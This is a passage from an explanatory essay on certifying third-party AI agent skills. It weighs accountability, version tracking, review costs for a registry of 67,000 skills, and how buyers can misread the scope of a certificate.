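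### Whether certification is worth having

A good certificate would make someone accountable. An assessor who signs a certificate for Minute Taker has a reason to trigger the error that exposes the leak, because customers will ask about the leak later. The publisher would also need an address for security reports and a plan for withdrawing a bad release. Many skills on public registries probably have neither.

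Certification would also give buyers evidence they could compare. At present, one publisher might offer a VirusTotal result and another a SkillSpector score. If an assessor tested both publishers' skills against the same requirements and published the tests, customers wouldn't each have to vet the skills from scratch. This could help small companies most, since they can't afford their own reviewers.

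Keeping up with new versions is a serious problem for any such scheme. ClawHub can create a new version even when only a skill's topics or categories change, so a certificate tied to the version number could lapse although the files were the same. Tying it to the content hash would solve that, but any edit to the instructions would still need a new assessment. The assessor could review just the changes, as long as they also checked how those affected the rest of the skill.

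The number of publishers is harder to deal with. Reviewing each of ClawHub's 67,000 skills once, at two hours per skill, would take 134,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work, and a proper test would probably take longer. Charging skill authors would cover some of the cost, but many would refuse to pay to give a skill away. The registry could end up with certificates for well-funded companies and little information about other publishers.

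For skills with powerful access, a reasonable compromise would be for an assessor to certify the publisher's release process once a year, and for the publisher to sign each release and attach its scan and test results. In each yearly audit, the assessor would also choose a few releases to examine. This would be much cheaper than certifying every version, although a bad release could still get through between audits.

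Buyers can also assume that a certificate covers a skill when it doesn't. "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a skill's page refers to the publisher's management system, and an agent's certificate may predate the skill. Koc and colleagues consider the setting in which an agent works part of whether to trust a skill, but an outside assessor knows little about that setting. For Minute Taker, the assessor cannot know who can read the team's channel.

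A company that uses certificates should ask for the scope statement, the date and, for a skill, the hash. If those match what it plans to install, it can reasonably skip some of the tests the assessor has already done. It still has to decide how the skill may be used, such as which meetings it may summarise.
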